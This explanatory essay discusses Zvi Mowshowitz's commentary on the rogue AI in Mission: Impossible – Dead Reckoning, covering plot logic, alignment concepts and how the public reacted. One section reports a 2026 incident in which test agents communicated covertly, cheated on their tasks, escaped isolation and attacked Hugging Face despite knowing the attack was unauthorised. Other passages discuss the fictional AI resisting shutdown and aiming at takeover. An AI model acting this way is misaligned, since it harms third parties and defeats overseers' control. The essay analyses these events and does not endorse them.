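# Zvi Mowshowitz on the rogue AI in Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning

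## The film, the post and how it came to be written

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* is a 2023 American spy film, the seventh in a series starring Tom Cruise as the agent Ethan Hunt. Its villain is the Entity, an artificial intelligence that has escaped its makers and that several governments want to own. Christopher McQuarrie directed the film and wrote it with Erik Jendresen, and Paramount released it in the United States on 12 July 2023. Critics liked it as an action film. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz liked it less as one, but thought it worth arguing about. He considered its account of how to stop a rogue AI nonsense, but thought it came close to the truth about how governments and audiences would react to one. About three months after he first made this argument, a White House aide disclosed that President Biden had watched the film, and Mowshowitz republished the argument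 as a separate post.

Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. He also posts it on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the notes for *Pick Your Poison*, his eleventh appearance on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he writes five or more long posts a week and is the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle.

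### The plot, as far as the argument needs it

The film opens aboard the Sevastopol, a Russian stealth submarine on its first voyage. An AI in the submarine's systems tricks the crew into sinking it with their own torpedo. Everyone aboard dies, the wreck settles in the Bering Sea, and the AI escapes onto the internet.

By the time Hunt enters the story, the world's powers are racing for a cross-shaped key in two parts, which they believe will give them control of the Entity. At a briefing in Washington, CIA director Eugene Kittridge explains that such control would be valuable because the Entity can take over defence, intelligence and financial networks anywhere. Hunt wants to destroy the Entity instead, and American agents chase him across Europe for the key.

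The Entity has no body, so it works through people, mainly Gabriel, a killer from Hunt's past who carries out its plans and repeats its forecasts. On a train near the end, Gabriel meets Denlinger, the US Director of National Intelligence, who proposes an alliance with the Entity. Denlinger explains that it began as a cyber weapon, which its makers meant to test by sabotaging the Sevastopol. The key opens a chamber in the wreck that holds the Entity's original source code, and anyone with that code could control or destroy the Entity. Denlinger is the only person who knows this, so Gabriel kills him. Hunt escapes with the complete key and now knows that it belongs to the Sevastopol. The sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), picks up from there.

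### Where the Entity came from

*Dead Reckoning* opened in the summer of 2023, but its rogue AI, the Entity, was not a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, after shooting had finished. Splice Today's *AI Reckoning* (2025) mentions that release date in connection with the film. The Entity was not part of the film when Cruise announced it in January 2019. Nicholas Hoult was cast as the villain in January 2020 but dropped out that spring because of a scheduling conflict, and the filmmakers came up with an AI enemy only after he left. Esai Morales replaced him, as Gabriel. The pandemic stopped an earlier start in Italy, so shooting didn't get properly under way until September 2020. It finished a year later.

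Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike when the film was in cinemas, partly over the use of AI in their trade. *Amid the Hollywood strikes*, a commentary from York University in Canada, calls the film eerily prescient for that reason and points out that work on it began in 2020. The filmmakers settled on their villain before most people had talked to a chatbot, but audiences saw the film eight months after ChatGPT came out, when AI was in the news every week. This gap matters for Mowshowitz too, because he draws conclusions both from what the filmmakers wrote and from how the public responded to it.

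### Four terms, and the film's example of each

Mowshowitz writes for readers who already know the vocabulary of AI risk, and he applies it to the film without stopping to explain.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. The Entity is a plain case of failure, because its makers wanted a weapon that would sabotage one submarine and got an AI that obeys nobody. Mowshowitz uses "alignment plan" more broadly, for any plan to control or stop a dangerous AI. He applies the phrase to the film's scheme to use the key and the old source code, although that scheme might destroy the Entity rather than align it. He calls Denlinger's offer of partnership the "Even Worse Alignment Plan".

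A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The film conveys the Entity's superintelligence mainly through its predictions. When Hunt spares Paris, an assassin who works for Gabriel, the Entity predicts that this will lead her to betray Gabriel, so Gabriel tries to kill her first. She survives and tells Hunt about the Sevastopol. The Entity can also break into the team's radio link and imitate a colleague's voice well enough to send Hunt the wrong way.

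In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and each version is better than the last at making the next, so the gains can compound. Mowshowitz describes the Entity as this kind of AI, one that learns and rewrites its own code. If he is right, the code in the submarine is from a much earlier version of the Entity than the one the governments are trying to catch, and much of his criticism of the plot depends on how different the two versions are.

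Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as survival and gaining power. An AI built to win wars and an AI built to file tax returns would both do worse at their jobs if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to avoid it, even if nobody programmed them to want to survive. Mowshowitz sees instrumental convergence in the loss of the submarine Sevastopol, which he lists among the early signs that the project was out of control. The AI's later escape is a better illustration, because nobody had asked it to slip away and spread through the world's networks, whereas damaging the submarine was roughly what the weapon was for.

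### From one sentence to a separate post

Readers often date Mowshowitz's argument to July 2023, when he published one sentence about the film in "AI #21", an issue of his weekly roundup. The sentence appeared in a list of subjects he was putting off for lack of time. He wrote that the film was good fun for people who like such films and had something interesting in it about how people would handle the situation. He also thought he could see in the film a struggle between a writer who knew how AI works and colleagues who did not care and often got their way.

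That last remark is a guess. Mowshowitz did not say which of the two credited writers he had in mind, and he cited nothing from the production. He inferred a quarrel because some scenes make sense to a person who follows AI and others make none, but one writer with an uneven understanding of the subject could have produced the same mixture.

Mowshowitz published his full argument at the start of August, in a long post titled "Barbieheimer: Across the Dead Reckoning". The title combines the names of four films from that summer, *Barbie*, *Oppenheimer*, *Dead Reckoning* and the animated *Spider-Man: Across the Spider-Verse*. *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* had opened on the same day, a little over a week after Cruise's film, and the pairing had become an event known as "Barbenheimer". Fortune (2023) reported that 20,000 members of one American cinema chain's loyalty scheme had bought tickets for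 both films, which together run 294 minutes, and that Cruise planned to see both on their opening day. The post spent far more time on *Oppenheimer* than on *Dead Reckoning*.

Mowshowitz's pages on *Dead Reckoning* already contained everything he would later reissue. He argued that the plan built around the key could not work and that nobody in the film or among its reviewers had noticed. He thought the film was right to show governments scrambling to own the Entity when they should have united against it. He complained that the script establishes that the Entity would win, then lets Hunt succeed anyway. He also remarked on how little anyone learns from the loss of the Sevastopol. He closed by asking whether all this was just fiction, and answered that the filmmakers' choices and the public's reaction to them were real.

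On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the most extensive action on AI that an American president had taken until then. An Associated Press story that day about the order's origins mentioned that Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. Mowshowitz quoted the passage in that week's roundup, *AI 36 in the Background*, and wondered whether he had been the one asking the wrong questions. He wrote that people worried about AI had hardly discussed the film, and that his own mentions were the most prominent he could recall, though not very prominent.

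In the same issue he told readers that he had put his thoughts on the film into a separate LessWrong post, *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways* (2023), which is now the version people usually cite. Its first sentence mentions Biden, so it cannot be older than the Associated Press story, and the roundup announcing it came out within days of the executive order. Mowshowitz presents the post as what he had written in the summer, apart from a new introduction and closing note, both about Biden. He left out a passage from the August post on the film's length, in which he asked why an AI with the world at its mercy would bother to torment one man.

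Three months before he or the public knew that a president had seen the film, Mowshowitz argued that it deserved attention as a picture of how people behave around a dangerous AI. The timing counts in his favour on that point. The news gave him a reason to reprint the case and a larger audience for it, but did not lead him to revise it. The claims about Biden in the introduction and closing note need separate evidence.

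### His verdict on the film as a film

Mowshowitz recommended all four films in August, but he was least warm about *Dead Reckoning*, which he called good but optional. The film averaged 81 out of 100 on Metacritic, a website that combines critics' reviews into a single score. He gave it about 70, his lowest mark that summer, compared with 95 or more for *Spider-Verse*, about 90 for *Barbie* and about 80 for *Oppenheimer*. He still ranked it above *Oppenheimer* for enjoyment alone.

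Mowshowitz's first complaint was length. The film runs for 163 minutes and ends in the middle of the story, as its title indicates. He would have cut 30 to 45 minutes. He would have kept the train and probably the airport but cut much of the rest, because several of the chases leave everyone roughly where they started. He thought the Washington briefing, in which the intelligence chiefs describe the Entity by finishing one another's sentences, was great and would have left it alone. His other complaint was the nonsense, which he thought went well beyond the computing. He also agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had reviewed the film, that giving the Entity a human face in Gabriel and a personal connection to Hunt was a mistake. Mowshowitz considered this worse than a lapse of taste because it suggested that the filmmakers had misunderstood what they were depicting.

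After the news about Biden, Mowshowitz said that the film now deserved a much higher rating than 70 and that anyone who had missed it should probably see it. He was half joking, and his reason was the film's new historical importance.

A more substantial change came in mid-November, in *AI 38 Lets Make a Deal* (2023). Mowshowitz was replying to two admirers of the film, one of whom had suggested that it might literally have saved the world. He conceded that the film had a lot of nonsense in it, but thought what mattered was that the heroes and some other important characters understand the stakes and respond reasonably, while the powerful behave irresponsibly and suffer for it. He had been less generous to the heroes in the post he reissued about two weeks earlier. There he wrote that only Hunt sees at first that the Entity has to be destroyed, that one other person later comes to agree,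 and that even those two talk about how nobody should have such power instead of saying that everyone is going to die. The two readings agree about the governments, and Mowshowitz did not say what had changed his mind about the heroes.

Three of Mowshowitz's points remain in dispute. He treats the film as a kind of evidence about how people would react to a dangerous AI, but some readers object that invented events aren't evidence of anything. He calls the plan to stop the Entity with its old source code obvious nonsense, while others think an early version might well contain the means to stop a later one. How closely the Entity resembles any AI that could exist is a separate question. He also writes that the film made Biden far more worried about AI, based on a remark by one aide, which may not support so strong a claim.

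## Does the film show how people would react to a dangerous AI?

In his LessWrong post *Mission Impossible*, Mowshowitz says he thinks *Dead Reckoning* is far closer to the truth than the idea that humanity would unite against a hostile AI. Some people expect that if an AI set out to kill everyone, people would immediately forget their other quarrels and resist together under somebody like John Connor, the human leader in the *Terminator* films. Mowshowitz tells anyone who relies on this to change their mind.

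### What nobody in the film does

The film's governments keep competing after they understand the danger. While the Entity is loose on the internet and attacking things at random, the intelligence agencies consider it sometimes useful for their own operations. Once it threatens everybody, they race for the key. At the Washington briefing, Kittridge talks about what control of the Entity would be worth, and Denlinger, who knows more about it than any other official, uses his knowledge to offer it a partnership. Mowshowitz stresses that the film explicitly establishes that the Entity wants everyone dead.

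Hunt wants to destroy the Entity, but for what Mowshowitz considers the wrong reason. He objects that nobody should have such power, not that trying to control the Entity will fail and get everyone killed. That objection assumes control would work, so an official who trusts his own government can accept it as a reason to keep the key from other countries and still go on looking for the key himself. If he believed control would fail, he would have a reason to stop.

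Mowshowitz treats the loss of the submarine Sevastopol as a warning shot, a smaller failure that could alert people before a catastrophic one. The early Entity was already disobeying instructions and showing unexpected abilities, yet its makers kept developing it, and hardly anyone worried when it escaped onto the internet. This is his weakest example, because the attack on the submarine was a secret test and few people in the film know what really sank it. Most governments had no warning to ignore, so his criticism fits only the people who ran the project.

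Mowshowitz's last complaint is that no character, Hunt included, suggests a way to survive that doesn't depend on the key, such as shutting down the internet, or proposes that governments work together to kill the Entity. He had seen no review or discussion that raised these options either, and he concluded that they lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as open for discussion.

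### Evidence about whom?

Mowshowitz says all this is "sort of" fictional evidence. He calls the filmmakers' choices and the audience's reaction "the real experiment".

Some LessWrong readers objected that the evidence is still fictional, whoever chose to write it. One conceded that films might teach something to people who study mass media, but recommended non-fiction for everything else.

The standard statement of their objection is *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, argues that storytellers and forecasters have different jobs. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example that films almost never show humanity suddenly going extinct, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch, even though that may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots. A forecaster can also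 say "I don't know", or put 30% on one outcome and 20% on another, but a storyteller has to pick one and fill in the details, and every added detail makes the whole less likely.

The harm comes when people reason from the story as they would from a case in history, even though they don't believe it happened. Yudkowsky's example is someone who asks whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*. That person has picked one very specific future out of an enormous number. Yudkowsky measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If it takes 100 bits to establish such a scenario, about 98 are needed just to find it among the alternatives, and the person who starts from the film has skipped that work.

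All of this counts against treating *Dead Reckoning* as a forecast. It counts less against Mowshowitz, because Yudkowsky makes an exception for treating an author's choices as evidence. He describes arguing about a character in a Vernor Vinge novel. Somebody had cited the character as a sign that Vinge expected little from linking brains to computers. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character did not exist. He decided he could still say that Vinge chose to depict the character that way, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's own forecast, and that this would give the choice "an appropriate weight of evidence". Mowshowitz appeals to the filmmakers' choices in the same way, though how much weight those choices deserve is still in dispute.

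A plot choice is evidence of what the writers believe only if writers with different beliefs would have chosen differently, and here they probably wouldn't have. A spy series needs rival spies, and Hunt would have none if the world united against the Entity, so even writers who were certain that governments would cooperate might have made them compete. Similarly, a serious proposal to shut down the internet could have made the chase for the key, which takes up most of the film, unnecessary.

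The way Cruise and McQuarrie work weakens the inference further, because some of the plot is there to connect the stunts. According to WBUR's *New 'Mission: Impossible' is the freshest movie in multiplexes right now* (2023), they like to shoot the action first and write the story as they go. The Ringer's *Tom Cruise, Hollywood's Superhero* (2023) adds that they filmed the motorcycle jump on the first day, and quotes Cruise saying that they would know from the outcome whether to continue or face a major rewrite.

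The script is better evidence of what its writers expected an audience to accept than of what a cabinet would do with real lives at stake and its own experts telling it that its plan could not work. The writers judged that viewers would believe in governments fighting over a superintelligence and would not ask why nobody tried anything else. That matters because politicians grow up with the same films as everyone else, and an unfamiliar proposal starts at a disadvantage in an emergency.

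Mowshowitz's argument is also useful even if the film isn't evidence of how people would react. If someone believes humanity would unite against a dangerous AI because of *Terminator*, that belief comes from fiction too. An equally believable story in which people behave differently is enough to cast doubt on it.

### What the reviewers noticed

His remark about reviewers is easier to check. Four pieces written around the film's release are consistent with it, although four is a small sample and he had read others.

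The reviewer for WBUR, a Boston radio station, finds it funny that the key to shutting down a digital monster is an actual little gold key. He also notices the ungainly plotting, but he thinks a character has a point in saying that details tend to get in the way, and he advises the audience to sit back. In The Ringer, the critic Adam Nayman calls the film an absorbing "string of implausibilities" and the key a pocket-sized MacGuffin, an object that matters only because everyone in the story wants it. Neither critic asks whether the plan would work or what else people might try.

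HuffPost's reviewer takes the AI much more seriously. She thinks the film gives a needed warning and asks how anyone could stop AI from turning into something worse. But she still treats the outcome as depending on who gets hold of the Entity, and says the film's open questions seem "less like plot holes" than like matters the characters are wrestling with. Of the four, The Conversation's article comes closest to the idea of disconnecting, as it dwells on the agencies' return to typewriters and on Hunt's team working offline. But those are ways to hide from the Entity, and nobody in the article proposes switching off the network. The article attributes the heroes' chances to human error, creativity and mercy.

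Mowshowitz also cites a review by Tyler Cowen, who came closer to the AI's logic. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen remarked on how far the film goes to make individual humans seem to matter. Cowen was in effect doubting that Hunt could make any difference against such an opponent, but Mowshowitz does not say that Cowen suggested another way to stop the AI.

Mowshowitz's claim still holds, but the four pieces don't support it equally. The critics at WBUR and The Ringer noticed that the story was implausible and didn't mind, as most people don't when they watch an action film. That they didn't mention the internet doesn't show what they would say in an emergency. HuffPost's review is better evidence for the claim. The reviewer believed the danger was real and wanted the public to worry about it, yet she still accepted the film's view that the question to ask is who gets the Entity.

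### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real event offers a better test than reviews do. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym and fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board improvised inside a system for installing software, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

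The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

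This is far less extreme than the Entity. It can show how people respond to an early warning, but not what governments would do under threat of extinction.

In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, people at OpenAI behaved much as Mowshowitz would have predicted. According to OpenAI's own timeline, an agent left a message for others on 12 May and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down the software-installation system. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July. OpenAI's training may even have encouraged this behaviour. Axios'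 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models had sometimes earned rewards in training for using unintended methods of this kind.

But the reason was different from the film's. As Mowshowitz describes them, the Entity's makers could see that it was out of control and weren't concerned. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, so they made the decision without information that another group had. This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues could not check it, because the earlier incidents in training and the company's own inquiry were outside the scope of their work.

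The resemblance to the film weakens after the attack, because nobody in the film does anything comparable to OpenAI's response after the Sevastopol sinks. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. On 26 August the company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

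Not all of this was a response to the break-in. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, and the second was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The break-in also doesn't fully explain "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of the leading AI companies. The letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it is about AI that automates AI research and so improves faster than people can understand or control. The text, which Mowshowitz reprinted a day later with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), does not mention Hugging Face. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited research on the same subject that it had published the month before. One OpenAI signatory did cite recent events, and the break-in probably led some people to sign, but the concern about automated AI research predates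 it.

The complaint that nobody proposes cooperation or a shutdown is a poor prediction of how people would react. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* (2026) reported that two members of Congress had introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, though the bill may have been in preparation before the attack, since bills take time to draft. Both proposals were modest, since they concerned the means to slow or stop AI and would not have slowed anything that summer. But influential people made them publicly in response to an incident far milder than anything the Entity does.

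The film is most realistic about rivalry. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would do better by cooperating but each has reason to fear being the only one who does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter. Willison (2026) recorded that in the same period he was warning that authoritarian governments might build AI models "more powerful than those built by the US". Anthropic had also discovered that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reported that Anthropic nevertheless said it did not need to slow down.

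Yet there is no sign that any government tried to get hold of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, and companies and countries kept competing to build the next one. In *Dead Reckoning*, governments fight over a single existing AI that nobody can copy. The film has no private company that causes the accident, announces it and then has to decide how long it can stop work.

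### How Mowshowitz read it

Mowshowitz discussed the break-in on The Cognitive Revolution on 4 August, three weeks before METR and OpenAI published their reports. He said that one could be both horrified by the companies' incompetence and grateful for it, because it had exposed the problem while the damage was still small. He also said that film scenes in which people run an obviously unreliable system, without being desperate enough to need it, used to look stupid to him but no longer did. In his view, if somebody had predicted two years earlier that OpenAI would lower its safeguards, leave its agents in an enclosure they kept escaping from, and not look for a week, people would have dismissed the story as absurd. According to OpenAI's later timeline, the delay was even longer, with eleven days between the new message board and the alarm.

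In 2023, Mowshowitz wrote mainly about rivalry and denial. He later gave much more weight to ordinary carelessness, which he admitted had surprised even him. He and others had discussed an AI talking or hacking its way out of a sealed box, but they hadn't considered that somebody might forget to block the box's internet access.

He still saw plenty of denial. Many people, including medical professionals with no stake in AI, told him the whole affair was marketing. He compared the reaction to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 satire in which television hosts treat an approaching comet as light entertainment. A campaigner for a pause in AI development had just appeared on a British breakfast programme, where, as he told it, the presenters agreed it was all very scary and moved on.

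Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about real people on the podcast. Many, he said, know that concentrated power is a real danger but don't quite believe in superintelligence, so they choose whatever protects them from concentrated power and hope that superintelligence never comes up. That may be true of some, but his comments on the open letter suggest another explanation. The signatories did not spell out the threat of extinction, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of that threat, accused them of understating it. Mowshowitz defended the wording, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. People who talk about power or oversight in public may also privately fear much worse and have picked the argument that others will listen to, an allowance Mowshowitz did not make for Hunt.

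The letter also made him more hopeful. In 2023 he had pointed out that nobody in the film proposes working together, but he now took the letter's signatures as strong evidence that more people were willing to act against the danger than he had thought.

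## Are the Entity and the plan to stop it realistic?

In *Dead Reckoning*, whoever holds the key can supposedly use the old source code in the Sevastopol to control or destroy the Entity. In *Mission Impossible*, Mowshowitz calls this obvious nonsense. By the time of the chase, the Entity has taken over the internet and rewritten its own code, and he sees no reason why an early version should give anyone power over the later one. He grants that most real alignment plans cannot work either, though he thinks some are worse than others.

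### What the old code could tell Hunt

The best defence of the plan came from a LessWrong reader who knew the film only from Mowshowitz's outline. It rests on goal preservation, the expectation that an AI rewriting itself will keep its present goals, because a version with different goals would not serve them. For example, an AI whose goal is to collect paperclips will hand its resources to a new version only if it expects that version to collect more paperclips, so it has no reason to build a successor with a different goal. The same reasoning applies to each later version, so the thousandth should have the same goal as the first, however much better it has become at achieving it.

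Now suppose the AI's original goal is to collect paperclips unless somebody emails it a picture of a juggling octopus. The AI uses its whole goal, including this exception, to judge whether a successor is good enough, even if the exception looks silly to a person. Version 1.0 would therefore not build a version 1.1 that never checked its inbox. Anyone who read the first version's code would then know how to stop any later version.

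The commenter applied this to the Entity by imagining that its makers told it to secure Russian naval supremacy in the Black Sea. In this scenario, the Entity concludes that the surest way is to sterilise the earth and then deploy drone battleships. Nobody can defeat it, but its old code might reveal that it will shut itself down for debugging if a senior developer at the Kremlin emails it the right identifier. Looper's *Mission: Impossible 7 - Who Is 'The Entity'?* tries to explain the villain, but the first film leaves room for this reading because it never settles what the Entity ultimately wants or why the wreck still offers a way to reach it. Mowshowitz takes it as established that the Entity wants everyone dead. The Black Sea example shows how that could be true and still be only a means to another goal.

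An exception that survives every rewrite may still be unusable. Suppose the paperclip collector values the paperclips it expects to collect at 100 and a proper shutdown, after the picture arrives, at 50. It will keep the exception but do everything it can to stop the picture from arriving, such as filtering its mail or getting rid of anyone who knows about the octopus. If the values are reversed, it will email itself the picture on the first day and never collect anything. Another commenter therefore required that the AI neither prevent the trigger nor bring it about, and that it still build the shutdown rule into every successor and helper it creates. The commenter thought that such a mind was conceivable and that its makers might well want it, without assuming that anyone knew how to make one.

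The Entity does not meet the first condition, because it sends Gabriel after the key. The same commenter suggested, while admitting it was a huge stretch, that the Entity might never wipe out the heroes because a shutdown rule makes it leave them alone as long as they are trying to trigger the rule. That doesn't fit with Gabriel trying to take the key from them.

A further reply disputed the idea that an AI has a single goal to preserve. How an AI behaves, how it believes it behaves and how it thinks it should behave in future can all differ, and each may change as it reflects or becomes more capable. When it rewrites itself, it will mainly follow its considered view of how it should behave. That view depends partly on what it has observed since it was switched on, which is not in any copy of the original code. The paperclip collector might stop at the sight of the octopus without valuing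 that reaction, much as a person who faints at the sight of blood would be glad to stop fainting. If it still collects paperclips after many rewrites, it probably does value paperclips, but somebody would have to send the picture to find out whether the octopus still stops it.

One reader answered that designers might prove mathematically which features an AI keeps when it modifies itself, and then build it so that the shutdown rule is one of them. The reader conceded that deep learning, the method behind today's models, offers no such guarantee, but thought a film could fairly assume a more tractable method.

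That is a fair defence of the story, but not of its realism. The source code of a modern language model is a fairly short program that does arithmetic on an enormous set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, and the model's behaviour comes from them. Nobody writes the model's goals into the program, so nobody could find a shutdown rule by reading it. Even if the wreck also held the weights, Hunt would recover only a file of numbers. Researchers could experiment on the old copy to look for inputs that disable it, since related models sometimes share weaknesses. But the Entity could run the same experiments on itself and fix what it found.

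Mowshowitz is right about any AI built the way companies build them now. "Obvious" is too strong, because the octopus argument takes some work to answer and might hold for an AI whose makers had planned for it from the start. But the Entity's makers lost control of it on a test run, so they probably couldn't have proved what it would preserve through a thousand rewrites.

### Denlinger's offer

Mowshowitz thinks Denlinger's proposal to partner with the Entity is even worse than the plan with the key, although he loves the scene. Denlinger expected to have bargaining power because only he knew about the source code, but this gave the Entity a reason to kill him, since his death would end the threat. He would have been safer if ten other officials had known too.

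Mowshowitz tells his readers that their own plans are presumably not quite so stupid, but that the difference may be small. He is warning against counting on a more capable AI to keep a bargain once it no longer needs the other side. Bargaining might make sense if the AI expected to depend on people for a long time, or if somebody could punish it for breaking its word. Denlinger could not arrange either condition. The Entity drops even Gabriel, who serves it faithfully, after he fails to get the key and is no longer useful.

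### How the sequel ends the story

Mowshowitz hoped the second film would do "the funniest thing possible". Somebody would get hold of the old code and try to use it, nothing would happen, everyone would die, and the franchise would be over. He expected the filmmakers to have Hunt save the day instead, in a way that also made no sense.

*The Final Reckoning* opens two months after the first film. The Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals with the help of a doomsday cult, and it wants access to a digital bunker in South Africa where it can survive the war it is about to start. Hunt dives to the Sevastopol and recovers the Podkova, the module the key was for. His colleague Luther Stickell has written malware called the Poison Pill. When Hunt plugs the Pill into the Podkova, the two devices trick the Entity into entering a portable drive instead of the bunker's mainframe. Grace,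 a thief who has joined the team, traps it there just before the missiles launch.

This plan is slightly better than the one in the first film because it doesn't rely on the old code alone. It also uses new malware and lures the Entity to a known place at a known time by exploiting its wish to survive. The Washington Examiner's *Mission: Impossible 8 is an artificial intelligence-obsessed mess* objects that malware has nothing to do with access to source code. That goes too far, since an attacker who can read a program's source code can find its flaws more easily. But those flaws have to exist in the version under attack, so Mowshowitz's original objection still applies.

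The drive is harder to defend. In *Mission Implausible*, Brad Berens points out that software can be copied endlessly, which makes it ridiculous to trap an AI in a single physical object. Copies need suitable computers to run on, and a nuclear war might leave very few. The Entity therefore has some reason to care about the bunker, but none to exist in only one place beforehand.

The sequel offers an answer to one of Mowshowitz's complaints. In *Barbieheimer Across the Dead Reckoning*, he noted that the first film explains why disconnecting individual computers is not safe, but not why nobody is frantically trying to shut down the internet. The Examiner's reviewer notes, with some derision, that the characters in the second film believe destroying the Entity would also destroy cyberspace. That would be terrible, though hardly worse than a nuclear war. The heroes trap the Entity and keep it.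 The British Film Institute's review, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, describes an ending in which Hunt receives power over mankind on a USB stick. Throughout the first film, he had insisted that nobody should have that power.

In *Zvi's 2025 in Movies*, Mowshowitz called the sequel his biggest disappointment of the year and gave it 2.5 out of 5, which on his scale means watching it was a small mistake. He thought it was "far dumber about AI" and had an idiot plot, one that works only if the characters are idiots. By comparison, he described *Dead Reckoning* as "remarkably smart about AI", which is surprising because he had dismissed its central plan as nonsense. He did not explain the praise, but he may have been thinking of how the film's governments behave or how powerful it makes the Entity.

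### An opponent that should have won

He had already complained in 2023 that the first film makes it very clear why humanity would lose and then ignores this. The Entity seems to know what everyone will do. It plants a bomb at the airport so that the heroes can disarm it with one second left and receive a message. Isolated computers are no protection, because it can blackmail or otherwise control the people who use them. It has broken into every security service and done little with the access. Hunt's team discusses the possibility that anything they try is part of its plan.

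Then Hunt palms the key and gets away with it. The Entity can speak in his ear in a friend's voice and tell him where to run, but it never uses this to get him killed. Mowshowitz also wondered why it would want the woman Hunt loves dead while sparing the colleagues who make his operations possible. The only coherent explanation he could find, though he didn't find it very convincing, was that the key is useless and the Entity is steering Hunt for some unrelated purpose. It is hard to see why the Entity would need Denlinger dead if the code he knew about were harmless, and the sequel rules the theory out.

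A vastly superior opponent can still lose. The Entity works through people, who make mistakes, and it may lack information because it cannot watch places with no cameras or phones. But the filmmakers made this excuse hard to use by having so many of its forecasts come true.

Tyler Cowen had made part of this argument in July 2023 in *Mission Impossible 7 (no real spoilers)*, a short and mostly unimpressed review on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He was most struck by the effort the film puts into making lone individuals decisive, and joked that two hours and 40 minutes had not been enough "to get a single individual to matter". A Bond film has a wire to cut or a button to press, and a villain in a remote lair. In Mission: Impossible, Cowen wrote, the filmmakers even work out the strategic game between the AI and the heroes, yet it isn't clear whose choices matter.

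Mowshowitz credits Cowen with a criticism of Gabriel, but Cowen's review never mentions Gabriel or his history with Hunt. Cowen complains that the AI should have stayed abstract and that the film visualises it in a "corny, stupid fashion", which could as easily refer to the images that represent the Entity on screens as to Gabriel. Mowshowitz himself argues that giving the AI a human face shows a misunderstanding of AI, and he is only partly right. An AI without a body would need people to act for it. Gabriel's old feud with Hunt is the implausible part, because the Entity has no reason to care about it.

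### The Entity's powers and real ones

Several experts dismissed the Entity when the film came out. The Washington Post asked Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, whether it accurately showed what AI could do. Hanna replied "It's absurd", and called its ability to break into basically any electronic system "pretty ridiculous", as quoted in AIPressRoom's *Biden Apparently Got Scared of AI After Watching the New "Mission: Impossible"*. A professor writing for Mind Matters (2023) objected to the idea of a sentient AI, though he was happy to be entertained by it. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni reviewed scenes from the film in a video for Insider. According to *Mission: Impossible's Entity Villain Gets Poor Review From AI Expert*, she accepted the imitation of a colleague's voice but not an AI that sets its own goals. *The Unrealistic Mission: Impossible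 Moment That Made An Expert Actually Laugh* reports that she laughed when Hunt's colleagues find the Entity in their communications and smash their equipment. Most AI models do not run on the user's device, so breaking it achieves nothing.

Sentience matters less than the professor thought. A chess program can beat people without feeling anything, and Mowshowitz's argument requires only an AI that pursues its goals effectively. Luccioni's point about goals is more serious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took up an aim that nobody had given them, but only as a way to try to pass their test. Instrumental convergence can explain why an AI would escape and gather power to do its job. But neither it nor the first film explains what job would lead a weapon for sabotaging submarines to plan the end of humanity.

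The Entity's abilities have become easier to believe since 2023. Quartz wrote that summer that the Entity can alter live video, imitate voices, defeat fingerprint checks, and organise large-scale mayhem.
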